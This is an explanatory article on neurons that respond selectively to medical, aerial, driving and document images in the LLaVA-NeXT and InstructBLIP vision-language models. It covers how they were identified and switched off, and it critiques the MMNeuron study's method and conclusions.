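# Neurons selective for medical, remote-sensing, driving and document images in multimodal models

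## How a vision-language assistant reads an image, and what a domain-selective neuron is

A vision-language assistant is an AI model that takes an image and a written question and returns a written answer. Most open assistants use a small module to connect two existing networks, a vision encoder that turns an image into lists of numbers and a language model that continues text. The same assistant can take holiday snapshots, chest X-rays, aerial photographs of cities, views from a car and scanned letters. Each of these kinds of image, with its own source and content, is an image domain. Some units inside the assistant, called domain-selective neurons, fire much more often on one or two domains than on the others.

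In *MMNeuron* (2024), Huo, Yan and colleagues looked for such units in two assistants, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, and called them "domain-specific neurons". Setting these neurons to zero changed accuracy little in most domains, and they concluded that the language model uses only part of the domain information it receives. The strength of that conclusion depends on what a neuron is in these models, the data used to represent each domain, and what switching a neuron off can test.

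### From an aerial photograph to an answer

An example from the study that illustrates how the model works pairs an overhead photograph of New York with a yes-or-no question whose correct answer is "no". The photographs in the study's remote-sensing set are 512 by 512 pixels at 15 centimetres per pixel, so each covers a square of ground about 77 metres wide.

Suppose the photograph goes to LLaVA-NeXT. Its vision encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, a 24-layer network trained on pairs of images and captions. The encoder accepts only squares of 336 by 336 pixels, so the assistant fits the picture to a grid of tiles that size, according to the LLaVA (2024) release post. For a square photograph, the grid is two by two. The encoder cuts each tile into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and returns one vector per patch, or 576 per tile, the number *Visual Funnel* (2025) gives for the model's predecessor, LLaVA-1.5.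 The assistant encodes the tiles separately and then joins their vectors into one sequence, according to *Script* (2025). The four tiles yield 2,304 vectors, each for a patch of ground about 1.6 metres wide.

A projector then converts these vectors into a form the language model can process, with the same length as the vectors that represent words inside the model. In the first LLaVA (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023), the projector was a single matrix W, applied as H = WZ, where Z holds the encoder's vectors and H the converted ones. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network, which LLaVA-NeXT also uses.

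That language model is Vicuna-7B, a chat model with 32 layers. The image vectors go in front of the question's vectors, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that the model then handles them much like extra words of context. Each position in the sequence, whether a piece of a word or of the photograph, is called a token. In every layer, an attention step lets each token gather information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each token on its own. The model turns the final vector at the last position into a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and it produces the answer from these probabilities. Any information from the photograph that contributes to "no" must therefore pass from the image positions to the end of the question.

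*InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) follows the same plan but uses a larger vision encoder, ViT-g/14, and a different type of projector, the Q-Former. At the model's default input of 224 by 224 pixels, the New York photograph becomes 256 patches, each covering ground nearly five metres wide. The Q-Former has 32 learned query vectors, each of which collects information from all the patches. The words of the question also enter the Q-Former, so questions about roads and roofs can produce different vectors from the same photograph. Vicuna therefore receives 32 image vectors in InstructBLIP, compared with more than two thousand in LLaVA-NeXT.

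LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP both use Vicuna's architecture, but with different weights. LLaVA-NeXT starts from Vicuna 1.5, and its developers trained the whole model, including the language model, on questions about images. For InstructBLIP, Dai and colleagues froze the image encoder and Vicuna and trained only the Q-Former, so the weights of every neuron in its language model come from text. If one of those neurons fires mainly on road scenes, it does so because the Q-Former learned to produce vectors that activate it.

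### What counts as a neuron

The neurons in question sit in the feed-forward steps. In the plain version of such a step, a vector h for one token goes in and a new vector comes out:

h′ = act(hW₁)W₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and act is a simple non-linear function. Each neuron has its own column of W₁ and its own row of W₂. The column is a pattern, and multiplying h by it gives a score for how well the token matches that pattern. Applying act to this score gives the neuron's activation, one number per token. The neuron then adds its row of W₂, multiplied by its activation, to the output. Researchers conventionally count a neuron as active on a token when its activation is above zero.

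Huo and colleagues print this formula for all the modules they study. It fits the vision encoders and the projector, but Vicuna inherits a different layer from LLaMA, the model family beneath it. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed the design, a gated layer:

h′ = (Swish(hW₁) ⊗ hW₃)W₂

The symbol ⊗ means that the two lists of numbers are multiplied entry by entry. A neuron in Vicuna is therefore the product of a gate, Swish(hW₁), and a value, hW₃, which can be positive or negative. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), whose method Huo and colleagues adapted, counts such a neuron as active whenever the gate is above zero and ignores the value. *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* (2024) describes this as a choice made for simplicity.

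The value still affects the neuron's output. With a gate of 2, a value of 0.5 adds the neuron's output direction once, a value of −0.5 subtracts it, and a value near zero does almost nothing. All three cases count as active, so a neuron can fire on nearly every token of an aerial photograph and contribute very little to the result. Conversely, an "inactive" neuron can still contribute slightly, because Swish dips just below zero for negative inputs (to about −0.28 at the lowest).

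Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 of these neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, and Vicuna-7B has the same layout. Huo and colleagues also include the encoder and the projector, and count 454,700 neurons in LLaVA-NeXT and 665,600 in InstructBLIP. The language model holds roughly three quarters of the neurons in LLaVA-NeXT and just over half in InstructBLIP.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A single neuron might fire on runways, zebra stripes and ruled ledger paper. Researchers call this polysemanticity, and the usual explanation is that a model needs to distinguish far more features than a layer has neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use those directions to store each feature as a pattern across many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many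 patterns. Features stored this way interfere a little when they occur together, but most features are rare, so the total interference is small.

A neuron's selectivity is always relative to the comparison set. A neuron that fires on aerial photographs and on none of the other four domains may still fire on carpets or circuit boards, which the comparison set did not include. The selection rule also doesn't require a neuron to respond to only one domain. It uses an entropy score, which is low when a neuron's firing is concentrated in a few categories. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that the language version of the rule keeps neurons shared by several languages as long as their score is low.

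### Five domains, five datasets

Huo and colleagues represent each domain by one public dataset of questions about images.

The common scenes come from VQAv2, a dataset of everyday photographs with short-answer questions. The study reports accuracy in per cent for this dataset and for the medical and remote-sensing sets.

The medical set, PMC-VQA (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), has 227,000 questions on 149,000 images from the biomedical archive PubMed Central. About 80 per cent of the images are radiology; the rest include pathology slides, microscopy and diagrams. In the multiple-choice version each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 per cent. About 30 per cent of the correct answers are "B", so always choosing "B" scores about 30 per cent. Zhang and colleagues gave the questions without the images to two language models, which scored 25.7 and 30.8 per cent.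 A score in the low thirties is therefore barely above what a model can reach without the images.

For remote sensing, Huo and colleagues use RS-VQA, which was introduced in *RSVQA* (Lobry, Marcos and colleagues, 2020). It has two collections, one of Sentinel-2 satellite images of the Netherlands and one of high-resolution aerial photographs of the north-eastern United States. Huo and colleagues used only the aerial collection, so their "remote sensing" neurons are selective for aerial photographs and were not tested on satellite images. A program generated more than a million questions from templates and OpenStreetMap, a map maintained by volunteers. The questions cover how many buildings there are, whether a road is present, and how large an area something covers. The answers come from the same map, so where it disagrees with the photograph, the answer based on the map counts as correct.

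*LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) covers driving, with questions about four-second clips from a car's front camera. Each question comes with several frames. The evaluation set has only 500 questions on 100 clips, with two human answers to each question. Since the answers are free sentences, Marcu and colleagues trained a text classifier, Lingo-Judge, to mark them. It receives the question, one human answer and the model's answer, and outputs a probability that the model is right. The higher of the two results counts. Lingo-Judge matched human labels 95 per cent of the time on held-out data, but it receives no video and was tuned to the annotators' style of answer, so it can overrate answers in other styles. LLaVA, without any training on the dataset, scored 49.4 per cent with Lingo-Judge and 39.0 with human raters, while another model, FUYU, scored 45.4 and 17.7. A Vicuna model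 that Marcu and colleagues trained on the dataset's text alone still reached 38.8 per cent.

The document set is DocVQA (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, 2020), which contains 50,000 questions on 12,767 page images, mostly from industry archives of the 1960s to 2000. Its score, Average Normalized Levenshtein Similarity, measures how closely an answer matches the correct text. *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2019) introduced this score so that small character-recognition errors would not reduce an answer's score to zero. The Levenshtein distance counts the single-character edits needed to turn one string into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer string gives a number between 0 and 1. The score is one minus that number, or zero if the number is 0.5 or more. If the page shows the ZIP code 80202 and the model answers 80262, one character in five is wrong, so the answer earns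 0.8 even though the ZIP code is incorrect. LLaVA-NeXT's training data included DocVQA, so that assistant has already trained on documents of this kind.

Huo and colleagues matched the size of the other evaluation sets to LingoQA's 500 questions, so a single answer moves the score by 0.2 points. The five scores are not comparable with one another, because 40 per cent means something different on a four-way choice, a learned judge and a similarity scale. Each domain also has only one dataset, and the datasets differ in question wording, answer format and number of images per question as well as in image content. A neuron selective for LingoQA may therefore be selective for road scenes or for long runs of image tokens.

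### The precedent of language neurons

The search for domain-selective neurons copies a search for neurons that prefer one human language. Tang and colleagues ran text in up to seven languages through LLaMA-2, BLOOM and other language models and recorded how often each neuron was active in each language. They kept the most selective 1 per cent and set the activations of those for one language to zero. When they did this to the Chinese neurons in the largest LLaMA-2, the average score GPT-4 gave its answers to Chinese questions fell from 4.30 to 2.46 out of ten, compared with 4.18 when they switched off randomly chosen neurons. One answer that should have been in simplified Chinese was a mixture of traditional characters and English.

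Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, took the opposite approach. They ranked neurons by how well each one alone detected a given language, then set the 1,000 best and 1,000 worst detectors to their typical values for that language. A small multilingual model that had never produced German without a prompt then did so in 95 of 100 attempts. The effect was much weaker in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, where the share of text in the target language rose from 14.5 to 35.7 per cent on average.

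The analogy between language-selective and domain-selective neurons is imperfect. A multilingual model has to write in some language, so language-selective neurons have an obvious role near the output. When an assistant answers "no" to a question about an aerial photograph, the answer contains nothing specific to aerial images. The domain is present only in the input, which is a reason to expect that switching off domain neurons will have weaker effects than switching off language-selective neurons, whether or not the model uses the picture well.

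Labels can also mislead. Tang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlap, and suspected that shared characters were the cause. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which uses the same entropy score, argues that much of what looks like language selectivity follows the writing system.

### Preference, necessity and readability

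Studies of selective neurons bear on three questions: whether a neuron responds more strongly to one domain, whether the model needs that neuron for the domain, and whether an observer can identify the domain from the model's vectors. Answering one does not answer the others.

Counting activations can show that a neuron prefers a domain, but testing whether the model needs that neuron requires an intervention. Researchers usually deactivate the chosen neurons by setting them to zero while the model answers, then compare the score with the undisturbed score. In a gated layer, setting the gate to zero makes the neuron's output zero regardless of its value factor. A fair test also deactivates the same number of randomly chosen neurons as a control, because any damage to a network may reduce accuracy. A cross-domain test is also useful, such as deactivating the medical neurons and measuring performance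 on driving images. A neuron can prefer a domain without being necessary to it if other neurons carry the same information or if its value factor stays near zero. A neuron with no preference can also be necessary. For example, one that helps produce "yes" and "no" would fire in every domain, and losing it would reduce performance in all of them.

One of two common tests of readability is a linear probe, a simple classifier of the form softmax(hA + b). Researchers train it on vectors h from inside the model, with labels such as "medical" or "driving". If it labels new images correctly, the vectors carry that information in a form that one matrix can extract. But the probe has its own weights, so its success is not evidence that the assistant's later layers extract the same information.

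The logit lens needs no training. It takes the vector h at an intermediate layer, skips the remaining layers and applies the model's own output step, LayerNorm(h)W, where W is the matrix that converts a final vector into a score for each vocabulary entry. This gives a list of words that the vector already resembles. For the New York photograph in InstructBLIP, the vector at the end of the question decodes to the correct "no". The second image token decodes far less clearly. Its most likely continuation is the marker that ends a text, with a probability below 40 per cent even at the last layer, but "Hermann" and "Baltimore" are among the candidates. Huo and colleagues take this as a sign that the decoded words reflect, to some extent, concepts in the picture. Baltimore is on the same coast as New York, but two names from one photograph are thin evidence. If a middle layer's vector decoded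 to no meaningful words, that would also prove little, because training fitted the output step only to the last layer's vectors.

The domain information a probe recovers may be the domain itself, such as whether an image is an X-ray or a road scene, or a medically important detail, such as a fracture. Images from different domains look so different that a probe should easily tell them apart at almost any layer, but that success doesn't show that a probe could also find the fracture.

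## How the selective neurons were located and where they lie

A probe can detect the image domain in a vision-language model's vectors, but it can't identify which neurons respond to that domain. Huo and colleagues looked for these neurons. They claim that vision-language models have neurons specific to kinds of image, much as text models have neurons specific to languages, and that these neurons are vital for interpreting images from their domain. They also use the neurons' positions to infer how the language model processes an image from layer to layer.

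In the original search for language neurons, Tang and colleagues ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language through their models. They worked mainly with base models because training as a chat assistant might have introduced other influences. The image study used about 20 million tokens per domain in LLaVA-NeXT, and both models it examined had already been trained as chat assistants.

### From firing counts to a list of neurons

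Huo and colleagues matched the five domains by token count, so the number of questions differs: 21,000 for common scenes, 15,000 for medical images, 14,000 for driving, 11,000 for remote sensing and 10,000 for documents. At this stage the assistant received only the image and the question. The later accuracy tests used longer prompts that requested a short answer or an option letter and, for driving, included a statement that the assistant was installed in a car.

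For each neuron and each domain i, they counted the tokens on which the neuron was active (M) and divided by all the tokens it received (N). The result is the neuron's activation probability for that domain:

p_i = M_i / N_i

Each neuron then has five probabilities. Dividing each by their sum turns them into shares that add up to one, and the entropy of the shares is the neuron's score:

p′_i = p_i / (p_1 + … + p_5)

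DAPE = −(p′_1 ln p′_1 + … + p′_5 ln p′_5)

If a neuron fires on 2 per cent of the tokens in each of four domains and on 30 per cent of the tokens from aerial photographs, its firing probabilities sum to 0.38. Dividing by that sum gives a share of 0.053 for each of the four domains and 0.789 for aerial photographs. Each small share adds 0.155 to the entropy and the large share adds 0.187, for a total of about 0.81 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural). The entropy can range from zero, for a neuron that fires in only one domain, to ln 5, or about 1.61 nats, for one that fires equally often in all five.

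The formula printed in the 2024 paper uses the raw probabilities p instead of the shares p′. This is almost certainly a mistake, since the paper defines the shares just before the formula and Tang and colleagues' formula uses them. The printed formula would rank neurons wrongly. The aerial neuron above would score 0.67, while a neuron that fires on 2 per cent of tokens in every domain would score 0.39 and so count as more specific. A neuron that fires on every token of every domain would score zero, which is supposed to indicate perfect specificity.

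The shares do not reflect how often a neuron fires overall. Probabilities of 0.002 in four domains and 0.030 in the fifth also give 0.81, although that neuron does not fire on 97 per cent of the tokens in its best domain. The method therefore also requires a neuron's activation probability in a domain to exceed a threshold before the neuron is assigned to that domain. Tang and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 in the largest LLaMA-2. The same rule gave 0.531 and 0.554 in two models of seven and eight billion parameters in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025). The aerial neuron in the example, with an activation probability of 30 per cent, would fall below all three thresholds. Huo and colleagues mention "a predefined threshold" but do not give its value. Every count they report depends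 on that value, because a lower threshold assigns more neurons to more domains.

The order of the two steps also matters. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) describes removing weakly active neurons first and then ranking the rest. Tang and colleagues rank first, keep the lowest 1 per cent, and then apply the threshold, so some of the selected neurons may not be assigned to any language. The image study uses the second order and reports that domain-specific neurons make up "less than 1%" of the total.

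Firing rates differ between the parts of a multimodal model, so Huo and colleagues selected the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest scores separately in the vision encoder, the projector and the language model. Some neurons in the vision encoders did not fire on any image and have no score, since the normalisation would divide zero by zero.

A percentile cut always selects some neurons, even if none is strongly selective. If the everyday photographs of VQAv2 were split at random into five groups and each group treated as a domain, 1 per cent of the neurons would still pass the cut, with scores close to 1.61. Huo and colleagues report how many neurons passed but not how low their scores were, so the counts alone cannot establish that the neurons are strongly selective.

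### How many neurons, and for which domains

The table gives the counts at the 1 per cent cutoff. The module sizes follow from the models' architectures and add up to the study's totals. The last column is the sum of the five counts divided by 1 per cent of the module's size.

| Module | Neurons | Common | Medical | Driving | Document | Remote sensing | Domains per selected neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
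| LLaVA-NeXT, vision encoder | 98,304 | 65 | 233 | 168 | 409 | 465 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, projector | 4,096 | 8 | 13 | 13 | 11 | 20 | 1.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, language model | 352,256 | 683 | 915 | 1,536 | 423 | 2,120 | 1.6 |
| InstructBLIP, vision encoder | 239,616 | 94 | 488 | 279 | 916 | 891 | 1.1 |
| InstructBLIP, Q-Former | 73,728 | 39 | 206 | 334 | 175 | 72 | 1.1 |
| InstructBLIP, language model | 352,256 | 410 | 774 | 1,567 | 556 | 1,419 | 1.3 |

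In LLaVA-NeXT's language model the five counts sum to 5,677, but 1 per cent of the module is about 3,520 neurons, so some neurons must belong to several domains. The selection rule allows this overlap, which also occurs in Tang and colleagues' results: their counts for seven languages add up to about 34,500, although they selected about 23,000 neurons. A neuron that fires on 60 per cent of the tokens from both aerial photographs and road scenes, and on 2 per cent elsewhere, has an entropy of 0.90, not far above the 0.81 of the neuron with a single domain. With a threshold near one half, it would count once for remote sensing and once for driving. The figures in the last column are minimums, because any selected neuron that failed the threshold everywhere would raise the average for the rest.

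Huo and colleagues repeated the selection with a 5 per cent cutoff to test its robustness. Remote sensing still had the most neurons in LLaVA-NeXT's language model, with 12,893 against 11,326 for driving, 10,839 for medical, 9,775 for common and 7,445 for document images. These counts total 52,278 assignments for about 17,600 neurons, an average of nearly three of the five domains per neuron, so "domain-specific" overstates how selective such neurons are. The counts also differ less between domains, with the largest in this module 1.7 times the smallest, compared with five times at the 1 per cent cutoff.

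In InstructBLIP's language model and vision encoder, the domain with the most selective neurons changes with the cut. In the language model, driving has the most at 1 per cent, but remote sensing has the most at 5 per cent, by 8,911 to 8,113. In the vision encoder, documents have the most at 1 per cent and remote sensing at 5 per cent. In the Q-Former, driving has the most at both cuts.

In the larger LLaVA-NeXT, which has a 13-billion-parameter language model, the domains rank in the same order by number of language-model neurons as in the smaller one: remote sensing (3,289), driving (2,518), medical (1,276), common (992) and document (605). The vision encoder counts are nearly identical to those in the table. This suggests that the procedure is stable, but the comparison covers only one model family, and both assistants share the same design, training recipe and five datasets.

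### Layers and the three-stage hypothesis

In the vision encoders, the selective neurons lie mainly in the shallow and middle layers, with document neurons concentrated closest to the input. Huo and colleagues attribute this to the images' content. A scanned page consists largely of lines and simple shapes, which vision networks tend to process early, while aerial and medical pictures contain buildings and organs, which require deeper layers. In InstructBLIP's Q-Former, driving neurons become more frequent near the output. Huo and colleagues guess, without having tested it, that the model has difficulty processing the wording of the driving questions there.

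In the language models of both assistants, the number of selective neurons per layer rises to a turning point in the middle layers, falls sharply, and rises again near the output. From this pattern, Huo and colleagues propose that a language model processes an image in three stages. It first aligns the projected image features with the space of word vectors, ending in a uniform representation. They argue that processing the domain information in this representation requires more domain-specific neurons. The model then generalises and interprets the features, using few domain-specific neurons. Finally, it produces the answer, which requires neurons specific to the task.

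The idea adapts an account of language neurons, in which the model has few such neurons where languages share a representation. In the largest LLaMA-2, Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 language neurons in the second layer, about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four layers. The similarity between the model's vectors for the same text in different languages followed the opposite pattern, rising quickly in the first layers, peaking, and then falling. In the image version, however, the uniform representation coincides with a peak of domain neurons. Huo and colleagues attribute the peak to the amount of domain information processed there, but they did not measure whether vectors from X-rays and road scenes grow more alike towards that layer. That comparison would also be harder to set up, because images from different domains have no equivalent of translated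 text.

Their evidence for the stages comes from the logit lens. They compare the place names decoded from the New York photograph, such as "Baltimore", with the finding that the French word "fleur" produces the English "flower" in Llama 2's intermediate layers. The decoded distribution stays spread over many candidates, so they describe an image token as a sparse mixture of concepts, unlike a single word.

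They also averaged the entropy of the decoded next-token distribution over image tokens and over text tokens, layer by layer. It stays high in the early layers, drops steeply in the middle ones, and rises slightly at the end. They match these three parts to the three stages. For the 13B model they print values at four depths:

| Layer | 0 | 11 | 28 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image tokens | 8.27 | 8.38 | 3.34 | 3.62 |
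| Text tokens | 8.18 | 8.47 | 2.44 | 2.27 |

If the logarithms are natural, an entropy of 8.27 corresponds to choosing among about 3,900 equally likely vocabulary entries, and 3.34 to choosing among 28. In this model, the rise at the end occurs only in the image tokens, while the entropy of the text tokens, where the answer appears, keeps falling. This fits poorly with the third stage, which concerns choosing the next word, because an assistant never has to write anything at an image position and its training doesn't score its predictions there. The steep drop in the middle is also weak evidence of domain processing, since Huo and colleagues describe the same overall shape for every domain.

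### What later work found about image tokens

The logit lens works poorly in early layers, where the alignment stage lies. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) instead compared image tokens with words in context. They ran about three million image captions through a language model and stored the word vectors at eight depths. They then described each image token using the words whose stored vectors were nearest to it. GPT-5 judged whether these words fitted the token's part of the image, and its judgments agreed substantially with those of human annotators.

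Averaged over 15 assistants and all the layers studied, this method made 68 per cent of image tokens interpretable, against 24 per cent for the logit lens. In the nine assistants that Krojer and colleagues built, the logit lens stayed below 25 per cent in the lower layers, while the new method mostly stayed between 60 and 85 per cent from the input onwards. Image tokens at the input were already closest to word vectors from the middle layers, around layers 8 to 16, and they changed very little across the network's layers. If "word space" means the contextual representations that a language model builds for text, then image tokens are largely in it before the first layer, so little further alignment is needed.

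The finding has limits for these assistants. In a 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, the share was only about a third, well below the figures for the purpose-built models. The captions and test images also came from general collections, and the study did not test X-rays or aerial photographs separately. A domain that is rare in the training data might well need more processing inside the language model than everyday images do. Krojer and colleagues add that they did not test whether the readable content affects the assistant's answers.

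They also found that the logit lens tends to return the word a model would predict next, which may differ from what a token represents. On a picture containing the written word "couch", their method returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato". "Baltimore" could also be a predicted next word, in which case it would not be evidence that the token represents a place on the east coast.

The logit lens gives firmer evidence about the later layers. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied it to LLaVA-1.5 with 170 photographs that each contained a large object. In the best layer for each photograph, 23.7 per cent of the tokens covering the object decoded to its correct name, and that layer was on average number 25.7 of 33. In a small Qwen2-VL model the share was 6.5 per cent, again in a late layer. They then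 blocked attention from the object's tokens and their neighbours to the last token, ten layers at a time. The assistant kept all of its correct answers when early layers were blocked, and 82 per cent of them when layers 15 to 24 were blocked. So the last token, which produces the answer, seems to collect object information mostly in the second half of the network, which agrees with the order of the three stages.

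The boundaries are less regular, and a single turning point for all images would hide their variation. In the examples in *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the tokens on a plate decode to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers on, while the tokens on a hat and a bowl decode to the right word in the earliest layers.

Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, found four stages instead of three, with a different test. They trained a probe at every layer of LLaVA-1.5, which uses Vicuna-7B, to name the breed of a dog from the vector at the last token. The question was always whether the image showed an animal. Then they changed the question and watched where the probe failed:

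- Replacing "show" with "feature" left the probe's accuracy fairly stable in layers 1 to 4 but cost it about 40 per cent at layer 13, so the wording of the question enters the vector in the middle layers.
- Replacing "animal" with "plane", which turns the correct answer from "yes" to "no", produced a loss that persisted in the deeper layers.
- Asking for "1 or 0" instead of "yes or no" let the accuracy climb from layer 12 to layer 15 and then fall, as the vector came to depend on the form of the answer.

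Yu and Lee conclude that layers 1 to 4 process the image, layers 5 to 11 combine it with the wording, layers 12 to 15 determine the answer, and the layers from 16 on put it into the requested form. The newer LLaVA-NeXT built on LLaMA-3 kept this division, while Qwen2-VL used fewer layers for the image and more for reasoning. The general progression from image to answer matches the three stages, but in the probe results formatting takes up the second half of the network, whereas in the neuron counts the last stage begins near the output. The probes also use only the last token, while the neuron counts cover all tokens. The probing study used only dog breeds, so it does not show whether X-rays or scanned letters are processed in the same layers.

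Another neuron study found the two types of assistant less alike than Huo and colleagues did. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) ranks neurons by how much they contribute to an answer and tests whether they respond to images or to text. The image neurons in InstructBLIP lie in shallower layers, while the modality-specific neurons in LLaVA-1.5 concentrate in deeper ones. The paper attributes this to InstructBLIP's Q-Former, which has already done part of the processing. These results don't contradict the two turning points in the firing counts, because the selection rule and the categories both differ. They do suggest that the distribution of selective neurons across layers depends as much on the selection rule as on the model.

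### Does a larger count mean a harder domain?

Huo and colleagues interpret the number of selective neurons as a measure of a domain's difficulty, arguing that the model handles the features of domains with few such neurons in a general way. On this basis, they see a wide gap in the vision encoders between remote sensing, documents and medicine on one side and common scenes and driving on the other. They also call InstructBLIP less proficient with questions about driving.

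The argument again comes from research on languages. Tang and colleagues counted 836 English-specific neurons in the largest LLaMA-2, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other six languages, and speculated that the dominant language of the training data needs fewer neurons specific to it. In that case, at least, the dominant language was known independently of the neuron count, since it is widely agreed that LLaMA-2 learned mostly from English.

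For image domains, accuracy is the obvious independent measure of difficulty. Scores on different datasets are not comparable, but scores on the same dataset can be compared across assistants, and both language models here have the same number of neurons. LLaVA-NeXT answers more questions correctly than InstructBLIP on common scenes (74.9 against 66.1 per cent), medical images (34.4 against 28.1) and remote sensing (42.5 against 34.7). It also has more selective neurons in all three domains (683 against 410, 915 against 774, and 2,120 against 1,419), whereas it should have fewer if more neurons meant more difficulty. Part of this is due to its larger total. As a share of all assignments, the medical figures are about equal, but LLaVA-NeXT's shares for common scenes and remote sensing are still larger. Documents do fit the hypothesis, since InstructBLIP scores 24.0 there against 59.2 for LLaVA-NeXT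 and has 556 document neurons against 423.

Comparing the 7B and 13B models gives a second check, and the neuron counts did not follow the difficulty of the domains. Remote sensing and driving were both much easier for the 13B model, which scored 54.2 per cent on remote sensing, up from 42.5, and 37.2 per cent on driving, up from 20.6. But their shares of the assignments in the language model barely changed. Remote sensing rose from 37 to 38 per cent and driving from 27 to 29 per cent.

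The neuron counts may depend on how distinct and uniform each dataset is. The entropy score favors neurons that fire on one dataset and not on the other four, which is easiest when a dataset's images resemble one another and differ from the rest. The aerial photographs were all taken from directly overhead, at the same height, over the same part of the United States. Everyday photographs vary widely, and some show streets, as the driving images do. Documents are hard to explain this way, since scanned pages resemble one another and yet have the smallest count in LLaVA-NeXT's language model. One possible reason is that, as Krojer and colleagues found, image tokens showing written words lie close to the vectors of those words. The language model may therefore represent a scanned letter much like ordinary text, which appears in the questions of every domain. Nobody has tested this conjecture,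 but it explains the counts at least as well as difficulty does.

### Domain or dataset

Each domain is represented by only one dataset, so the neuron counts may reflect features of that dataset as well as the kind of image. The possible causes are not equally serious in the two assistants.

Question style should matter little in LLaVA-NeXT. Dividing twenty million tokens by the study's sample sizes gives roughly 950 to 2,000 tokens per question, of which only about a sentence is text. The image comes before the question, so activations at the image positions depend only on the image, as *Encoded but Unused* points out about its logit-lens rankings. The vision encoder never receives the question.

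Question wording can distort the results much more in InstructBLIP. Its language model receives only 32 image vectors, so the question makes up a far larger share of the input, and the wording also affects the image vectors themselves. A neuron that responds to the template phrasing of the remote-sensing questions would look like a remote-sensing neuron. Some of the 1,419 that Huo and colleagues counted in InstructBLIP's language model may be responding to this phrasing.

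Other differences affect both assistants. The aerial photographs are all squares of the same size, so LLaVA-NeXT always divides them into the same grid of tiles. Neurons that respond to position in the sequence, or to the repeated views in the several frames of a driving question, could be mistaken for domain neurons.

The source of an image and the wording of the prompt can both change how a model processes the image. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, studied Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5 by taking the internal vectors from one image and inserting them while the model answered the same question about another. If the answer switches, the inserted vectors carried the information that decided it. When Qwen3-VL had to locate an object among synthetic coloured shapes, its answers always followed the image tokens. On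 the same task with natural photographs, 90 per cent of its answers followed the text tokens, to which the model had already transferred the information. When naming an object, the model read the image tokens directly if the question was open, but relied much more on the text tokens if the prompt listed the possible answers.

Salazar and colleagues did not count neurons, so their results cannot be used to work out how many of the 2024 study's neurons depend on the dataset. They do make it unsafe to treat a difference between two datasets as a difference between two kinds of image. A safer test would use at least two datasets per domain and count a neuron as selective only if it prefers both. For remote sensing, the second dataset could have been the Sentinel-2 satellite images in the same benchmark. For driving, a run with one frame per question would separate the effect of road scenes from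 that of repeated views. The study on writing systems and languages gives a reason to expect that some neurons would fail this test.

No published study appears to have repeated the search for these five image domains in a newer assistant. Surveys since 2024 have instead sorted neurons by modality. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) covers LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL 2.5. Of some 352,000 neurons, 5.4 per cent have a probability above 80 per cent of being visual neurons, and 14.2 per cent have a probability above 80 per cent of being text neurons. Many of the others have no clear type, and the survey does not separate neurons for X-rays from those for road scenes or scanned letters.

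## Switching the neurons off, and the argument that domain information is under-used

To test whether the assistants depend on their selective neurons, Huo and colleagues set the neurons to zero and measured accuracy again. For each domain, they switched off that domain's neurons, first in one module at a time and then in all modules together, and tested the assistant on questions from the same domain.

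Even the largest intervention in the 7B LLaVA-NeXT switches off only 2,605 neurons, about 0.6 per cent of the network's total. These are the remote-sensing neurons in all three modules. The smallest switches off the 756 neurons for common scenes. The models generated their answers by beam search, which keeps the five most likely partial answers at every step and returns the best complete one.

### Accuracy without the selective neurons

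The table gives the scores for the two main assistants and the 13B version of LLaVA-NeXT, with columns in the same order as the neuron counts above. The paper's own accuracy table puts remote sensing before documents, but its other main tables put it after, so the last two columns are easy to confuse when comparing the tables.

| Model | Neurons switched off in | Common | Medical | Driving | Document | Remote sensing |
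|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | nothing | 74.9 | 34.4 | 20.6 | 59.2 | 42.5 |
| | vision encoder | 75.8 | 34.3 | 24.6 | 58.3 | 42.1 |
| | projector | 74.9 | 34.4 | 24.2 | 59.2 | 42.5 |
| | language model | 75.7 | 34.5 | 24.2 | 59.0 | 41.0 |
| | all modules | 73.5 | 34.5 | 24.2 | 57.0 | 38.5 |
| InstructBLIP | nothing | 66.1 | 28.1 | 20.6 | 24.0 | 34.7 |
| | vision encoder | 66.9 | 31.0 | 21.8 | 23.8 | 34.8 |
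| | Q-Former | 67.1 | 32.4 | 20.0 | 24.6 | 33.1 |
| | language model | 67.1 | 32.6 | 24.2 | 24.4 | 35.5 |
| | all modules | 68.6 | 30.9 | 18.0 | 23.8 | 33.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | nothing | 83.6 | 34.8 | 37.2 | 74.7 | 54.2 |
| | vision encoder | 84.1 | 33.8 | 34.0 | 74.4 | 51.2 |
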